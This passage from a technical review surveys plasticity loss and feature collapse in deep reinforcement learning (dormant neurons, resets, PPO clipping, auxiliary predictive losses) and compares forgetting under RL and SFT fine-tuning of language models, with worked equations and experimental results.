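The same researchers tested plasticity by training saved copies of DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow agents to match the outputs of randomly initialized networks. Copies saved later in training did modestly worse in most environments, including games with frequent rewards.

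### Early experience and dormant neurons

An agent can have good data and still fail to learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated four-legged robot and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. The agent collected 100 data points, was updated 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

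Nobody would use the first experiment's training setup in practice, so a second experiment used a milder setting of nine updates per step, and this agent also did badly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The original network had therefore failed to learn from data that was good enough.

In the gridworld experiment of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, fresh networks collapsed as well. The difference is probably due to the training targets. Each fresh gridworld network trained on targets from its degraded predecessor, whereas the fresh robot agent received only the recorded experience and generated its own targets.

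As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SPR, an Atari agent, resetting only the final layer raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. (The average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.) For SAC, resetting the whole network raised the average from 501 to 656 on a set of robot tasks. The SPR result suggests that the features below the final layer were still usable, although the reset may also have improved them by changing the gradients they received afterwards.

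Resets work because the agent's experience is kept outside the network, in a replay buffer. Emptying that buffer at each reset was highly damaging. A language model in ordinary reward training has no comparable store of its pretraining text, so resetting its layers would restore some plasticity but delete concepts that the reward data could not rebuild.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the share of dormant neurons in DQN agents rose steadily during training. Here, they counted a neuron as dormant if its average activation was exactly zero.

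To find out why neurons go dormant, the researchers first trained a network to classify images, without reinforcement learning. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When the researchers shuffled the labels from time to time, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play, so that the input data didn't change. Dormancy still rose with the usual bootstrapped targets, but fell with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormancy, and they can cause it even without any reward.

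Removing the dormant neurons had no effect on an agent's score. The network had stopped using each neuron by the time it went dormant, so the harm is in losing what the neuron could have learned later. To test this, Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent with many dormant neurons to copy a much better agent. The agent with dormant neurons got worse over time, while a randomly initialised network kept improving. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormant neurons.

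Their more specific remedy, ReDo, gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. With ReDo, DQN could benefit from more updates per step, whereas ordinary DQN collapsed. Performance also collapsed when random neurons or the most active ones were recycled instead, so the benefit depends on choosing neurons that the network isn't using.

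Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that networks can lose plasticity without being trained on reward, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained one network on a sequence of thousands of two-class problems, such as cats against houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early problems. By the 2,000th problem, it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, at every step size they tried.

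They then trained a simulated ant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), rewarding it for moving forwards. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, and most of its network's units had gone dormant. The floor and the reward function stayed the same throughout, so only the agent's behaviour and the resulting data and targets changed. The decline under PPO shows that the problem isn't confined to Q-learning.

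### Why PPO's clipping does not protect the representation

PPO is a policy gradient method that developers also use for RLHF. It trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then makes several passes over the batch. The policy changes during these passes, so the data become less and less representative of it. PPO tries to limit the change by comparing each action's new probability with its old one:

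$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5. Training raises the probability until it reaches 0.6. Above 0.6 the expression is flat, so this sample contributes no gradient. This limit on how far the policy can move is the trust region.

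PPO's clip doesn't pull back a probability that has moved too far, and it doesn't stop updates from other samples from changing that probability. The second weakness matters little when the features are rich, because an update for one state hardly affects a very different state. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) examines the case where the features have collapsed to a single number.

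In an example with two possible actions, states $x$ and $y$ have features $\phi(x) = 1$ and $\phi(y) = 0.5$. The probability of the first action in state $s$ is $\sigma(d\,\phi(s))$, where $d$ is the difference between the actions' final weights. This probability starts at 0.5 in both states, and the action's advantage is positive in both. When $d$ reaches 0.41, the probability in $x$ reaches the limit of 0.6, and samples from $x$ stop contributing gradient. The probability in $y$ is still only 0.55, so updates from $y$ continue until $d$ reaches 0.81, which raises the probability in $x$ to 0.69. If the feature of $y$ were 0.1 instead, the probability in $x$ would end up at 0.98. The policy therefore leaves the trust region even though each sample stops contributing at its own limit.

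Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using two types of activation function for each robot. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. It collapsed sooner when training made more passes over each batch, but it also collapsed with fewer passes if training lasted long enough.

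In the games where the policy collapsed completely, all the neurons in the actor's last hidden layer were inactive. The output then depended only on a constant, so the agent chose from the same nearly uniform distribution of actions in every state. In the game Phoenix, a failing value estimate can't explain this feature collapse, because the critic's rank was still high at that point. The actor had also become much worse at fitting random targets, which helps explain why it did not recover.

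The researchers describe a feedback loop. As the features of different states become more alike, updates for one state increasingly affect others, and clipping limits changes in the policy less. Larger policy changes then degrade the features further. The evidence that similar features weaken clipping is good. Around the collapse, probability ratios went far outside the clipping limits, while among agents with rich features the ratios had no significant correlation with feature rank. The claim that larger policy changes degrade the features depends more on the results of the researchers' interventions, and they limit their causal claim mainly to the period around collapse.

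Their main intervention, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty on changes in the features themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}} \sum_t \lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function rather than its output, because an inactive neuron passes back no gradient from its output. Actors trained with PFO had fewer inactive neurons, higher rank and more plasticity, and they exceeded the clipping limits by less. None of the PFO runs collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame, two of the games where PPO had collapsed.

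PFO is strong evidence that controlling the features can prevent the failure. It is weaker evidence about long-term preservation because its anchor is the policy from one batch ago, and small changes can add up to a large one over many batches. A fixed anchor, like those used to stop pretrained game agents from forgetting, would resist this accumulated change.

A further experiment links the actor's collapse to rare rewards. When actor and critic shared all but their final layers, performance improved in some games with frequent rewards, but in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the features collapsed completely. Because these games also differ in other ways, the researchers tested the effect of rare rewards within a single game, Phoenix, where sharing had helped. When they hid each reward from the agent with 90% probability, sharing became harmful. The value loss can evidently damage a policy's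 features when actor and critic share a network and rewards are sparse.

### Is low rank a cause or a symptom?

Extremely low feature rank must hurt performance, because the final layer can't give different outputs to states with identical features. Researchers disagree about whether low rank also causes poor performance in less severe cases, such as 50 active directions out of 512, and whether it is what makes a network slow to learn.

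The best evidence that rank plays a causal role comes from raising it directly. Kumar and colleagues added the penalty $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$ to the loss, which pushes the largest and smallest singular values of the features towards each other. On small sets of recorded play, this improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the results were mixed, with a median gain of 20.6% for Rainbow and a median drop of 11.5% for DQN. Kumar and colleagues say the penalty "only addresses a symptom". It also shrinks the features overall, which might account for part of the benefit.

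An experiment by Lyle and colleagues is evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that a healthy representation helps only by providing a large number of directions. They appended the outputs of a random, untrained network to Rainbow's features, which gave the final layer extra directions, but the agents did no better than ordinary Rainbow.

Low feature rank and plasticity loss can also occur separately. In the gridworld control, the network was new at the start of each cycle, so it had lost no plasticity, yet its rank still collapsed. The Atari agents in games with frequent rewards became worse at fitting new targets without a consistent fall in feature rank. The Atari evidence is weaker, because a wider survey of 57 games by the same researchers found that Rainbow's rank declined in most of them after the first 10 million frames. Still, neither problem seems to require the other,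 which would make sense if both often have a common cause.

In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of about 50 remedies, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) suggest what that cause might be. As an agent improves, its value targets get larger. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so large, moving targets produce large, unstable gradients, which make the weights grow. Large weights may then produce low rank, inactive neurons and a loss surface so sharply curved that small steps have unpredictable effects. The survey therefore recommends measuring gradients, weight sizes and curvature rather than rank and inactive neurons. It also stresses that most of these links are correlations that nobody has shown to be causal.

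An earlier study of agents trained on recorded data, which Klein and colleagues discuss, found that the relation between rank and performance depended on choices such as the learning rate and activation function. Only a collapse to very low rank reliably identified failing agents. Moalla and colleagues similarly put the dangerous range for Atari at single-digit ranks. These results suggest that extreme collapse causes failure, while a moderately low rank is mainly a warning sign.

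Architectural remedies fit this reading, since the successful ones do much more than add directions. Sokar and colleagues made DQN's layers two and four times wider, which helped only slightly and left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same. Larger networks have worked better with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, and layer normalization, which rescales the inputs to a layer's activation functions to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. BroNet and SimBa, two designs for the critic, use both. Klein and colleagues recommend layer normalization as one of the first things to try. It keeps activations in range, lets gradients reach inactive neurons and changes the effective learning rate, but nobody knows which of these effects is responsible for the benefit.

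The recommendation doesn't hold in every case. The survey describes layer normalization as very helpful on a simulated dog but harmful on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization, dropout and the Adam optimizer all made plasticity loss worse in their experiments. They had more success with a penalty on large weights, and the most with continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a tiny fraction of little-used units. For the ant, using only the weight penalty kept the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

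The Atari results are a poor guide to how soon collapse would occur in a language model. Transformers normally have residual connections and normalization, whereas the PPO networks that Moalla and colleagues studied were small and had no normalization layers. A pretrained transformer also begins reward training with rich features, so updates for one prompt should have less effect on very different prompts. Collapse could still occur during long RL runs on language models.

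Restoring plasticity also doesn't necessarily preserve learned concepts. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and Rainbow lost much of their ability to learn when the task kept changing, and that an activation function called CReLU reduced this loss. CReLU outputs both $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, so one half is active whenever $x$ isn't zero. But new learning still interfered with old, and the agents could not make effective use of their past experience.

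## Adding predictive losses in deep reinforcement learning

A more direct way to keep a distinction in a network is to train the network on a second task that depends on that distinction. Researchers call the extra objective an auxiliary loss. In deep reinforcement learning, the second task is usually to predict something about the agent's own experience. Agents already record their observations and actions, so the targets need no extra labeling, and every step provides one even when the reward is zero.

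### The losses and how they join the reward gradient

In these agents, an encoder (the lower layers) turns an observation $o$ into features $\phi(o)$, and several output parts, called heads, use those features. One head estimates values or chooses actions, and another makes the predictions.

In reconstruction, the extra head tries to reproduce the observation from its features, with a loss such as $\lVert d(\phi(o_t)) - o_t\rVert^2$. A close relative predicts the next observation from the current features and the action. Contrastive learning replaces drawing with recognition. The network has to tell what really came next from decoys taken from other moments, which it can't do if every observation has the same features. In latent self-prediction, the target is the network's own features for the next observation:

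$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \lVert g(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

Self-prediction doesn't require generating pixels, but the encoder can reach zero error by outputting the same constant for every input.

Whichever loss the researchers choose, they normally add it to the reward loss with a weight $\lambda$, and the encoder receives the sum of the two gradients:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}.$$

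Suppose the reward gradient on one weight is 2 and the predictive gradient, which is multiplied by $\lambda$, is −3. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the sum is 0.5, so the weight moves in the same direction as it would under the reward gradient alone, but more slowly. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum is −1, so the weight moves in the opposite direction. If the agent has found no reward and its value estimates are all zero, only the predictive gradient changes the weight.

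*Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016), an early study of this approach, also tested whether prediction has to continue during reward training. Some Atari agents' encoders learned predictive tasks on 100,000 steps of random play and then trained on reward alone. Others trained on both losses together, using recent experience. On Pong, joint training did better for every task. Guessing which actions the agent had taken between observations failed as pretraining but helped when trained alongside the reward. The researchers attributed this to random play looking less and less like the agent's experience as the agent improves, whereas joint training uses data from the new situations the agent reaches.

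### Why self-prediction need not collapse

Agents trained with self-prediction often do well despite the loophole. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained why for a linear model in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature. Let $x$ and $y$ be vectors that pick out the current and next state, so that $\Phi^\top x$ is the current state's list of features. A matrix $M$ predicts the next features from the current ones:

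$$L(\Phi, M) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M^\top \Phi^\top x - \text{sg}(\Phi^\top y)\rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, so the update treats the target as fixed even though the same encoder produced it. The analysis also assumes that $M$ is always the best possible predictor for the current features and that $\Phi$ changes in infinitely small steps.

With the target held fixed, $\Phi$ and $M$ affect the loss only through their product $\Phi M$. Write $G$ for the gradient with respect to that product. The chain rule gives

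$$\nabla_M L = \Phi^\top G, \qquad \nabla_\Phi L = G M^\top.$$

Because $M$ is optimal, its gradient is zero, so $\Phi^\top G = 0$. The features follow $d\Phi/dt = -GM^\top$. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives

$$\Phi^\top \frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\,(\Phi^\top G)\,M^\top = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big) = \Big(\Phi^\top\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\Big)^{\!\top} + \Phi^\top\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = 0.$$

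The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ contains the inner product of every pair of features, and because it stays constant, so do their lengths and the angles between them. Two features that start at right angles stay at right angles, and neither can shrink to zero. As in ordinary regression, the best linear predictor has already used all the linear information in the current features, so its remaining errors are uncorrelated with them. Each update is therefore perpendicular to all the existing features and can rotate them without shrinking them.

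Both conditions are necessary. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder can also reduce the error by changing the target. Halving all the features halves both the prediction and the target, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Following the full gradient gives $d\lVert\Phi\rVert^2/dt = -4L$, so the features shrink as long as any error remains.

A state that always leads back to itself, with a single feature that starts at 1, illustrates the other condition. The best predictor is $m = 1$. If $m$ is stuck at 1.5, the prediction is 1.5 and the target is 1, so the encoder shrinks the feature to reduce the error. The target shrinks too, so the prediction stays 50% too high and the feature decays as $e^{-1.5t}$.

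Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly generated environments, starting with two perpendicular features. The features began to line up when they removed the stop-gradient, and also when they kept it but added noise to the optimal predictor. With ordinary step sizes, the features partially collapsed even with the stop-gradient and an optimal predictor.

The theorem guarantees only that the number of directions stays the same. A second result describes what they come to represent if transitions are symmetric (going from one state to another is as likely as going back) and the features start out perpendicular and of equal length. Training then moves the features towards the distinctions whose current value best predicts their next value. For example, if an agent crosses between two halves of a room with probability 0.05 per step, the left–right distinction keeps 90% of its expected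 value from one step to the next, while a light that flickers at random keeps none. The objective squares these numbers, so self-prediction favours the longer-lasting left–right distinction, which scores 0.81, over the light, which scores 0.

### What happens in deep networks

A deep network's predictor is never exactly optimal, and the reward loss changes the encoder at the same time. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extended the theorem to predictions that depend on actions and to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but still for linear models and without the reward loss. They then measured what happened in real agents with three kinds of target. An online target lets the gradient through. A detached target is the current encoder with a stop-gradient. A slowly updated target comes from a second encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$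 trail behind the main encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

On four simulated robots, the encoders began with a full rank of 50. With online targets, the rank collapsed and scores fell. The collapse was worse for robots with more measurements. Detached targets and slowly updated targets both reduced the problem.

The results were different on 20 MiniGrid tasks, small maze puzzles where the agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward only on success. On average, encoders with slowly updated targets kept their rank, but those with detached or online targets lost rank during training, as did an agent with no auxiliary loss. The theory covers detached and slowly updated targets equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. One plausible reason is that a slow target gives an imperfect predictor time to catch up, which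 brings training closer to the theorem's assumption. Slow targets are common in practice. For example, *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses one for agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience.

Another option is to penalize collapse directly. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a typical pair of penalties, one for features that vary too little across a batch and one for features that duplicate each other. Without such penalties, a very low error in a model that predicts its own features can mean that the features have collapsed, leaving nothing to predict. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports on a model of this kind that uses its predictions to plan. When its anti-collapse term was removed, prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths, while planning success on the four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88%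 to 40%, 56% to 18% and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, but success fell considerably on all four tasks.

### A broken vase

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a cup to the kitchen. It can arrive with a vase in the hall intact (state $A$) or broken (state $B$), and the vase never affects any reward. Every action then has the same value in both states, so the value loss asks only that

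$$w\cdot\big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) = 0,$$

where $w$ is the final layer's weights. The encoder can satisfy this by giving the two states identical features. It doesn't have to, because the difference could survive along a direction that $w$ ignores, but nothing in the loss protects it there.

Real agents trained only on reward seem to lose a lot of this kind of information. Shelhamer and colleagues froze the features of trained Atari agents and attached new heads to test what information they could recover. One task was to spot a frame that had been swapped for one from a nearby moment. In four of six games, the heads reached only 33 to 43% of the accuracy of a network trained end to end for the task. They reached 91% in Pong and did better than the end-to-end network in Breakout. On another task, guessing actions, the range was 56 to 81%. The losses were large but partial, and some of the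 missing information may still have been present in earlier layers.

Suppose we add a loss for predicting the next observation. The shards appear in one pixel, which is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it isn't, and the vase is broken in half of the robot's experience. If the encoder merges $A$ and $B$, the best prediction for the pixel is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it separates them, the error is 0. Merging therefore adds $0.25\lambda$ to the loss per step, so the gradient pushes the encoder to separate the two states even though no reward depends on the vase.

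Latent self-prediction gives weaker protection. An encoder that ignores the vase in every state also ignores it in the next state, so the vase is missing from the prediction target and the error can still be zero. More generally, Ni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an encoder good enough to predict rewards and observations is also good enough to predict rewards and its own next features, which is enough to predict value. Neither implication holds in reverse. Minimizing the self-prediction loss doesn't require keeping the vase, so if self-prediction keeps it, that is because of how training proceeds from its starting point. The tendency to keep lasting distinctions should help here, since a broken vase stays broken, but Tang and colleagues prove that tendency only for symmetric transitions, and breaking a vase is irreversible.

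Training an encoder to predict observations can also lead it to leave out the vase. Suppose the encoder has room for one more feature, and the hall has a television that alternates predictably between two pictures. If the pictures differ in 400 pixels, encoding which one comes next reduces the expected error by $400 \times 0.25 = 100$. If the shards appear in four pixels, encoding the vase reduces it by 1. The loss then favours encoding the television by a factor of 100, regardless of what the robot's owner cares about.

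A predictive loss also doesn't train the model to retain a fact that has no effect on later observations. If the robot leaves the hall for good, or somebody sweeps up and replaces the vase before the next observation, remembering that the vase broke doesn't improve any prediction. *Vision-Predictor-Action* similarly notes that its anti-collapse penalties can keep features varied without making them sensitive to the differences that matter for the task.

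Ni and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant detail by adding 16 to 256 random numbers, or distractors, to the robots' measurements. As the number of distractors grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own features. Agents with no predictive loss did worse than both, although their training did not require them to model the noise. On the simulated ant, every method did badly with 128 distractors. Networks evidently have to learn to ignore distractors, and those trained on reward alone learned this poorly.

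### A small test of what prediction adds

*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) examined the effect on representations more closely. The agent had to find a hidden reward in an 8-by-8 grid, which it saw as an image from above. Fang and Stachenfeld compared Q-learning alone, Q-learning with a full predictive loss, and Q-learning with only the part of that loss that pushes the representations of randomly chosen states apart. All three learned from experience collected by a random policy, so better exploration can't explain the differences.

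With enough features, all the agents learned the task, but the one with the predictive loss needed the fewest training steps. It also worked with a much smaller encoder output. Q-learning alone left a larger share of the encoder's output units dormant. Cosine similarity between random pairs of states started high for every agent, and fell less with Q-learning alone than with either extra loss. Many of the distinctions between states had never formed, which is a different problem from the collapse of a good representation.

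The version that only pushed states apart is the most informative comparison. It spaced the states evenly, regardless of which were neighbours, and lacked the predictive loss's advantage when the encoder was small. So when features are scarce, it helps if the representation reflects how states lead to one another as well as keeping them distinct.

The benefit vanished as the researchers made the transitions more random, and the linear theory suggests why. If each move in a symmetric environment has probability $\varepsilon$ of landing the agent in a random state instead, every distinction keeps only $1-\varepsilon$ of its former predictability. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each distinction's score in the squared objective falls to a quarter of its original value, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the agent can learn nothing from what comes next.

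The researchers also froze the trained encoder, moved the reward and retrained only the value head. The value head learned the new location faster when the encoder had been trained on longer-range predictions, apparently because those encoders captured the layout of the whole grid and not just which squares were adjacent. This is probably the study's most relevant result for concepts that aren't needed for current rewards but might be for later ones.

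### Does the extra target have to be a prediction?

The strongest evidence that it doesn't is Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), a method from Lyle and colleagues. InFeR adds $k$ extra heads $g_i$ to the network and trains them to keep producing a scaled-up copy of what they produced before any training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2.$$

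The main experiments used $k = 10$ and $\beta = 100$. The initial weights $\theta_0$ are random, so the targets contain no information about what happens next in the game. InFeR still improved Rainbow's overall results across 57 Atari games, mostly in games where Rainbow had been well below human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN that had never scored a point without InFeR overtook ordinary Rainbow late in training once InFeR was added, without any change to its very simple exploration method.

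When rewards are rare, much of the benefit of an auxiliary loss may come from having any stable target that requires different outputs for different inputs. Lyle and colleagues appended random features to Rainbow and found no such benefit, so the target has to be used to train the learned layers.

The InFeR results are compatible with Fang and Stachenfeld's experiment. Random targets can prevent the encoder from collapsing, but they don't determine which distinctions it keeps, and this matters more when the encoder has little capacity. InFeR is also closer to an anchor than to a predictive loss, because it keeps the network's outputs near their initial values. In these agents, the initial network was random. Applied to a pretrained network, the same loss would preserve outputs that already depended on learned concepts.

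Lyle and colleagues also tried an auxiliary loss that lies between InFeR and real prediction. The agent had to predict the future totals of random signals, as though they were rewards. This raised feature rank, and it also raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge.

### When auxiliary losses hurt

In complex games with frequent rewards, the same random-signal task could slow learning. Lyle and colleagues suspect interference between the random signals and the real objective. InFeR also slowed progress in some games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. When Lyle and colleagues doubled the width of the last hidden layer, this disadvantage shrank, disappeared or sometimes became an advantage. This suggests that the two losses had been competing for limited room in the network, as in the television example, but with a random target instead of the screen.

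Real predictions can also hurt. In experiments by Shelhamer and colleagues, agents pretrained to spot swapped frames finished with 105% of the ordinary agent's score in Qbert but only 37% in Breakout. Pretraining on a form of reconstruction was mostly harmful. Combining three tasks (predicting rewards, spotting swapped frames and guessing actions) was much safer, with final scores between 99% and 111% of the ordinary agent's.

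Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) tested a self-predictive loss more recently in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*. Their method, REPPO, learns a value function from the current policy's experience, without a replay buffer. Removing the self-predictive loss from REPPO made only a small difference on average when each batch held about 131,000 steps of experience, but a larger one when batches were a quarter of that size. But self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that it helps the value function retain information when reward provides little, and interferes when reward is already informative.

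Their conjecture fits the Atari results, although nobody in these studies tested it by varying only the frequency of reward. The benefit also varies between tasks with similar kinds of reward. In *NASDAQ* (2026), adding next-observation prediction to a Q-learning method raised the average score relative to a standard agent from 1.55 to 1.79 across five simulated robots. The one-legged hopper improved from about 1,700 to 2,860 points, but the two-legged "half-cheetah" hardly changed, from about 16,600 to 16,740.

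Designers can also limit the interference with a small adapter network. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts one between the shared features and the self-prediction target. The adapter can help match the target, which leaves the shared features freer to serve the value function. But it probably weakens any protection the loss gave to distinctions that the value function doesn't need.

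### Self-prediction at scale

Larger networks have more room for both objectives, so auxiliary losses should help them more and harm them less. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO at four network sizes on two simulated robots. With reward alone, larger networks did little or no better than smaller ones, and on the half-cheetah they sometimes did worse. Adding losses for predicting the next features, the reward and the end of the episode improved PPO at every size.

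Obando-Ceron and colleagues also trained MR.Q, an agent that uses the same kind of predictions only to shape its representation, on many tasks at once. Across ten groups of tasks, it matched or beat Newt, which learns a predictive model and plans with it. They conclude that the main benefit of learning a model comes from the representation, not from planning.

One of their controls weakens this conclusion. They removed MR.Q's encoder and fed the raw measurements directly to the actor and critic. This simpler agent also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where they tried it, so beating Newt doesn't require a predictive representation. The full MR.Q did better than the simpler agent in three of the four groups and about equally well in the other. That is better evidence for prediction, but removing the encoder changes the architecture as well as the loss. The PPO experiment provides cleaner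 evidence, though on only two robots.

Self-prediction can itself fail when an agent reuses its data heavily. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, studied agents that make 20 updates for every step of experience. They argue that this much reuse makes the self-predictive encoder overfit, in addition to causing the well-known problems with value estimates. They add two penalties much like those in *Vision-Predictor-Action*. At 20 updates per step, the penalties improved TD7, which already used self-prediction, by about 22%. Adding self-prediction to SimbaV2, one of the strongest agents for simulated robots, also improved it, and the penalties improved it further.

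Almost all of these agents started with random weights, so the experiments show how prediction helps to build and maintain distinctions, but not how well it protects distinctions learned in pretraining. Obando-Ceron and colleagues came closest to a pretrained start when they gave MR.Q camera images processed by DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. MR.Q again beat Newt in all five groups of tasks. But the researchers kept DINOv2 frozen, so reward training could not damage what it had learned.

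## Reward training against imitation in language models

Training can erase much more from a pretrained language model than from an agent that starts with random weights. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much such a model forgets when it learns a new task by RL or by SFT. RL usually caused less forgetting. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to the reward itself, the use of the model's own answers, or the fact that RL leaves the model closer to where it started.

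### Equal gains, unequal forgetting

The comparison in *RL's Razor* is cleaner than the one by Elcock and colleagues because its RL runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can. RL and SFT used the same prompts. In RL, the model received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while in SFT it imitated correct answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

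To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the chat models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. A higher learning rate often increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing only one run of each method could be misleading. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-off each method could reach.

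At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models' scores on earlier tasks were almost unchanged, while the SFT models' scores fell. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on earlier tasks. Even the larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had to forget a lot to reach high accuracy on chemistry.

RL also changed the model's representations less than SFT did. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, CKNNA similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. These scores were computed on random Wikipedia paragraphs and measure general drift, not whether any particular concept stayed intact.

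### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from its original ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. This would be convenient if true, because developers could measure it during training without any data from the old tasks.

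Testing the idea takes hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT trained the network on one arbitrary correct labelling, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL rewarded any correct label. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

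Runs from both methods fell on one curve, and the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained only 34 to 58%, and changes in the activations predicted forgetting just as poorly. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, so other causes may also contribute.

A third factor that increased both distance and forgetting could produce this correlation. To test for that, the researchers constructed labels that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the original network's preferences. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. Both results are evidence against the view that imitation is inherently destructive, though they come from the small classifier.

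It is still unclear why changing a model's answers on one task should damage its performance on another. Shenfeld and colleagues observed that the training steps with the largest KL changes also tended to move the weights in directions that made the model worse at classifying clothing, but they say they have no mechanistic explanation.

### Why RL tends to stay close

Suppose the original model answers a question with A, B, C or D, and both B and C are correct. It can reach perfect accuracy by dropping A and D and scaling up the probabilities of B and C, or by imitating a teacher that always answers C.

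| | A | B | C | D | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Its own correct answers, reweighted | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Teacher who always answers C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |

The first divergence is $0.667\ln(0.667/0.3) + 0.333\ln(0.333/0.15) = \ln(1/0.45) \approx 0.80$, and the second is $\ln(1/0.15) \approx 1.90$. Both policies always answer correctly, but imitating the teacher moves the model more than twice as far from its starting point.

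No policy that is always right can do better than 0.80. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, $p$ the original distribution and $q$ any distribution over $S$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

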